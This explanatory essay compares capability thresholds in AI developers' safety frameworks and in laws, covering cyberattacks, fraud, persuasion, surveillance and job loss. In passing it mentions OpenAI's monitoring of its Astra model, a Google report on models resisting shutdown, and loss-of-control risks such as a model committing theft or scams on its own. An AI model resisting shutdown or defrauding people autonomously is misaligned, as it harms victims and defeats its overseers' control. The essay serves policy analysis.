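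The companies also use fixed baselines, so that a new model doesn't seem safe just because it is compared with the last one. OpenAI compares a model's help with weapons to that of tools available in 2021, and Google compares harm to a world without generative AI. Both policies still allow weaker safeguards if a rival has already released a comparable model with few protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and find that overall risk did not rise meaningfully.

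Crossing a threshold doesn't always trigger the response the policy describes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* called for halting development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the policy before any model reached that level. When OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached it for cyberattacks, the company paused only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

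Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described revising the policy as future work. By then, the company had added monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The threshold slowed OpenAI down and led to resource-intensive protections, but the company was still working out what those protections should be less than three weeks before it released Astra.

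### What the laws cover

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set risk thresholds. They cover catastrophic risks, defined as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage these risks, but lets each developer choose its own capability thresholds.

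Under SB 53, the damage must come from a single incident, which excludes nearly all fraud. The average business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025 cost about $120,000, so it would take more than 8,300 separate crimes to reach $1 billion. OpenAI, however, includes theft and extortion that a model commits autonomously among the risks of losing control of a model. Its compliance policy might therefore cover a system that ran scams without human direction, but would not cover one that helped a human scammer.

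The EU's AI Act uses a threshold based on computing power instead. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce the model's risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the accompanying code of practice, which names four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A company that follows the code has to consider manipulation even if its own policy leaves it out, as OpenAI's does.

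Three proposals in the US Congress would let the federal government, not just the developer, decide that a model is too dangerous to release, though none had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and stop dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, allow limits on how quickly capabilities grow, and make developers liable when a model harms outsiders through actions nobody intended. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and contains no binding federal safety standards.

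### Karnofsky's criteria

Companies published their first thresholds with little explanation of how they had chosen them. Karnofsky tried to supply an explanation by proposing five criteria for a good capability threshold, which he calls a "tripwire".

For a capability to get a threshold, there must be a plausible way for it to cause harm. The risk must also be hard to reduce, because a company can apply cheap safeguards immediately and doesn't need a plan for later. Without safeguards, there must be a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or at least a nontrivial likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. Finally, the capability must be described precisely enough to guide a demanding test, and it must be able to appear fairly soon.

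Of the six entries on his list, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, and the other two concern persuasion and the automation of AI research. The damage estimates behind them were rough, and he expected further work to add or remove entries.

Biological weapons easily pass the damage test, since a pandemic can cost trillions of dollars, as COVID-19 did. It is less clear whether hacking passes. Karnofsky cited the 2017 NotPetya attack, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage, but noted that many years have no attack on that scale. He thought it plausible that a large number of new exploits could push annual damage into the tens of billions, but considered the argument weaker than for some of his other entries.

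### Why he left out fraud

Fraud fails Karnofsky's test because he counts only the damage that would remain after people responded. He expects early incidents to lead banks and other institutions to spend more on fraud detection, some of it using the same kind of AI the criminals use. This would reduce the opportunity for fraud before losses became too large.

The 2025 figures support his conclusion better than his reason for it. Reported US losses linked to AI were about $893 million. Gallup's survey suggests a much larger number. If scams involving AI cost as much as the others, 12% of its estimated $68 billion in scam losses would be about $8.2 billion. Both numbers are below $10 billion, and both include losses that would have happened without AI. But there is little sign that institutions were getting ahead of fraud in general, since total losses reported to the FBI rose from $16.6 billion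 to $20.9 billion in a year.

The costliest frauds may also be the hardest for banks to stop. A bank can block a payment that a thief makes with a stolen password, but victims of investment fraud usually send the money themselves because they believe in the investment. To prevent the loss, the bank has to overrule its customer, perhaps after the scammer has spent weeks warning them that banks don't understand cryptocurrency.

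Defenders would have to adapt much more to stronger models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $34.2 billion a year worldwide in harm from phishing, account theft and business email compromise. Defenders would have to prevent 71% of that harm to bring it below $10 billion. This is only a rough indication of how much banks would have to do for Karnofsky's argument to hold.

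Even the full $34.2 billion might not meet his criterion, because it is the combined cost of many crimes rather than the cost of one catastrophe. The phishing part alone comes from about 1.9 million extra successful attacks. Whether fraud deserves a threshold therefore depends less on its total cost than on whether people are willing to add up separate crimes.

Meta's 2025 framework sets a threshold for large-scale automated scams as well as for serious computer attacks. But the scam threshold applies only to long-running scams that do widespread economic damage, which excludes the ordinary spear phishing that small models could already do.

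### The dispute over persuasion

Karnofsky included persuasion in his list even though he found it hard to put a dollar value on the damage. A model would cross his threshold if it dramatically increased the number of people who change their vote, or take some other action, per dollar a campaign spends. To test this, persuasion experts would design the best campaign they could around the model. Researchers would then randomly assign volunteers to that campaign or to a traditional method such as television advertising, and compare the cost of each changed vote.

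He also saw that a ban could backfire. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibited using their models for political persuasion, which would leave a very persuasive model mainly to people willing to break the rules or steal it. Letting everyone use it might be fairer, but could also make it easier to turn money into political power.

OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion from its start in 2023. At the highest risk level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The April 2025 version removed the category. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the solutions had to come from society. It said it would continue to restrict political campaigning with its products and investigate influence operations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive".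 He agreed that society had to respond but thought OpenAI still had a responsibility of its own.

Five months later, Google did the opposite and added "harmful manipulation" to its framework. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google told Axios it had developed new tests for the capability, some involving human participants.

Google and OpenAI both think that manipulation does its damage slowly and that society can defend itself. For those reasons, Google recommends against security measures that would seriously hold back innovation, and it calls its threshold exploratory. The companies differ mainly on whether to measure a poorly understood capability before release. OpenAI's 2026 compliance document lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but sets no levels for it, because OpenAI considers monitoring after release more useful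 than testing beforehand.

### Whether larger models persuade better

Experiments give some support to OpenAI's decision, because persuasiveness grows slowly with model size. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 models write messages arguing for positions on ten US political issues, and showed them to 25,982 people. The best models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of the larger models' advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic, which fairly small models could already do.

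In a later experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model increased the shift in people's opinions by about 1.6 percentage points. Extra training for persuasion made far more difference, increasing the shift by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

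On this evidence, a sudden jump in the persuasiveness of frontier models seems unlikely, which weakens the case for a threshold that only the largest models could reach. But the researchers also trained a small open-weight model to be about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's alternative, monitoring, would miss a campaign that ran such a model on its own machines.

Karnofsky's measure could identify a cheap model of this kind because it measures effect per dollar. In a hypothetical campaign, each conversation costs 5 cents in computing power and changes the vote of one person in 50, so each changed vote costs $2.50. But the participants in these experiments were paid to talk to a model. If finding each willing voter cost the campaign another $5, each changed vote would cost $252.50, and a more persuasive model would matter less than a cheaper way to get people's attention.

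### Surveillance and job loss

OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability help explain why surveillance and job loss have no thresholds. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Surveillance could count as a new harm, because OpenAI includes outcomes that were previously impossible at the same scale or cost. A model that reads a whole population's messages for a thousandth of the price of human readers would qualify. But OpenAI defines severity by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and someone who stays home from a protest for fear of being watched suffers none of them. A government could therefore use surveillance to end free political life in a country without causing harm that OpenAI defines as severe.

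Job loss could easily be large enough. If five million people each lost a year's pay of $60,000, they would lose $300 billion in total. Job loss fails mainly on the last criterion, because it would probably happen over years and governments could compensate the people affected. The cost of fraud is counted without subtracting the criminals' gains, so workers' lost income could be counted the same way, even if total output rose and an economist saw only a transfer from workers to the owners of the machines.

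There is a reasonable case for leaving surveillance and job losses to governments. A developer that refused to sell any model capable of replacing workers would lose much of its business to competitors. A company also shouldn't decide alone which police work is legitimate or how many translators a country needs. Laws can regulate how AI is used, whatever model is involved. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans the indiscriminate collection of facial images to build recognition databases and restricts live facial recognition by police. Unemployment insurance helps people who lose their jobs to any kind of machine.

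Part of this defence would also apply to cyberattacks. Several companies' models can now complete a simulated intrusion, so no single model causes that risk either, but OpenAI and Google still have thresholds for it. The appeal to law works better for employment than for surveillance. Governments have reasons to act on unemployment because they lose tax revenue and votes when it rises, but a government that wants to watch its critics has reasons not to restrict surveillance, and the EU's rules don't apply to national security.

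A threshold for job loss could require a developer to warn the government, without restricting the model, when the model first does most of an occupation's work acceptably for less than a worker's wage. The warning might give retraining programmes a head start of a year or two.

### One catastrophe or many smaller harms

One objection to thresholds based on single incidents is that small harms may add up to more than a catastrophe. An attack with a 1% chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage has an expected cost of $1 billion a year. Crimes that did an extra $5 billion of damage every year would cost five times as much, yet no single crime would come near the limit in SB 53. The objection is serious for thresholds for computer attacks, since common crimes account for nearly three quarters of the estimated harm that a model like Mythos Preview would add.

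This argument has less force for biological weapons. A 0.1% annual chance of an attack that kills a million people means 1,000 expected deaths a year. If a government values preventing each death at $10 million, preventing them all is worth $10 billion a year, twice the cost of the crimes in the example. Many people would give the attack more weight because no one could undo it, whereas a bank or an insurer can return stolen money. Focusing on catastrophes is therefore easier to justify when the harm is measured in lives.

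Thresholds could instead cover the total harm in a year, as the estimate in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does, but many useful products would cross them. Cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, almost all in separate crashes, and nobody proposes to stop selling them when deaths reach a set number. Governments require licences, insurance and safer designs, and keep adjusting the rules as the evidence changes. Continuing regulation of this kind is probably better suited to fraud and job loss than a threshold is.

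Someone has to be responsible for preventing a harm, however. The US has a road safety agency that counts deaths and can order a manufacturer to recall a car. Responsibility for a scam is spread among the developer whose model wrote the messages, the company that carried them, the bank that sent the money and the police, who usually don't hear about it. Each can reasonably say that another was better placed to stop it. For job loss, no one is even a candidate, because no US agency can make a developer change a model that puts people out of work.
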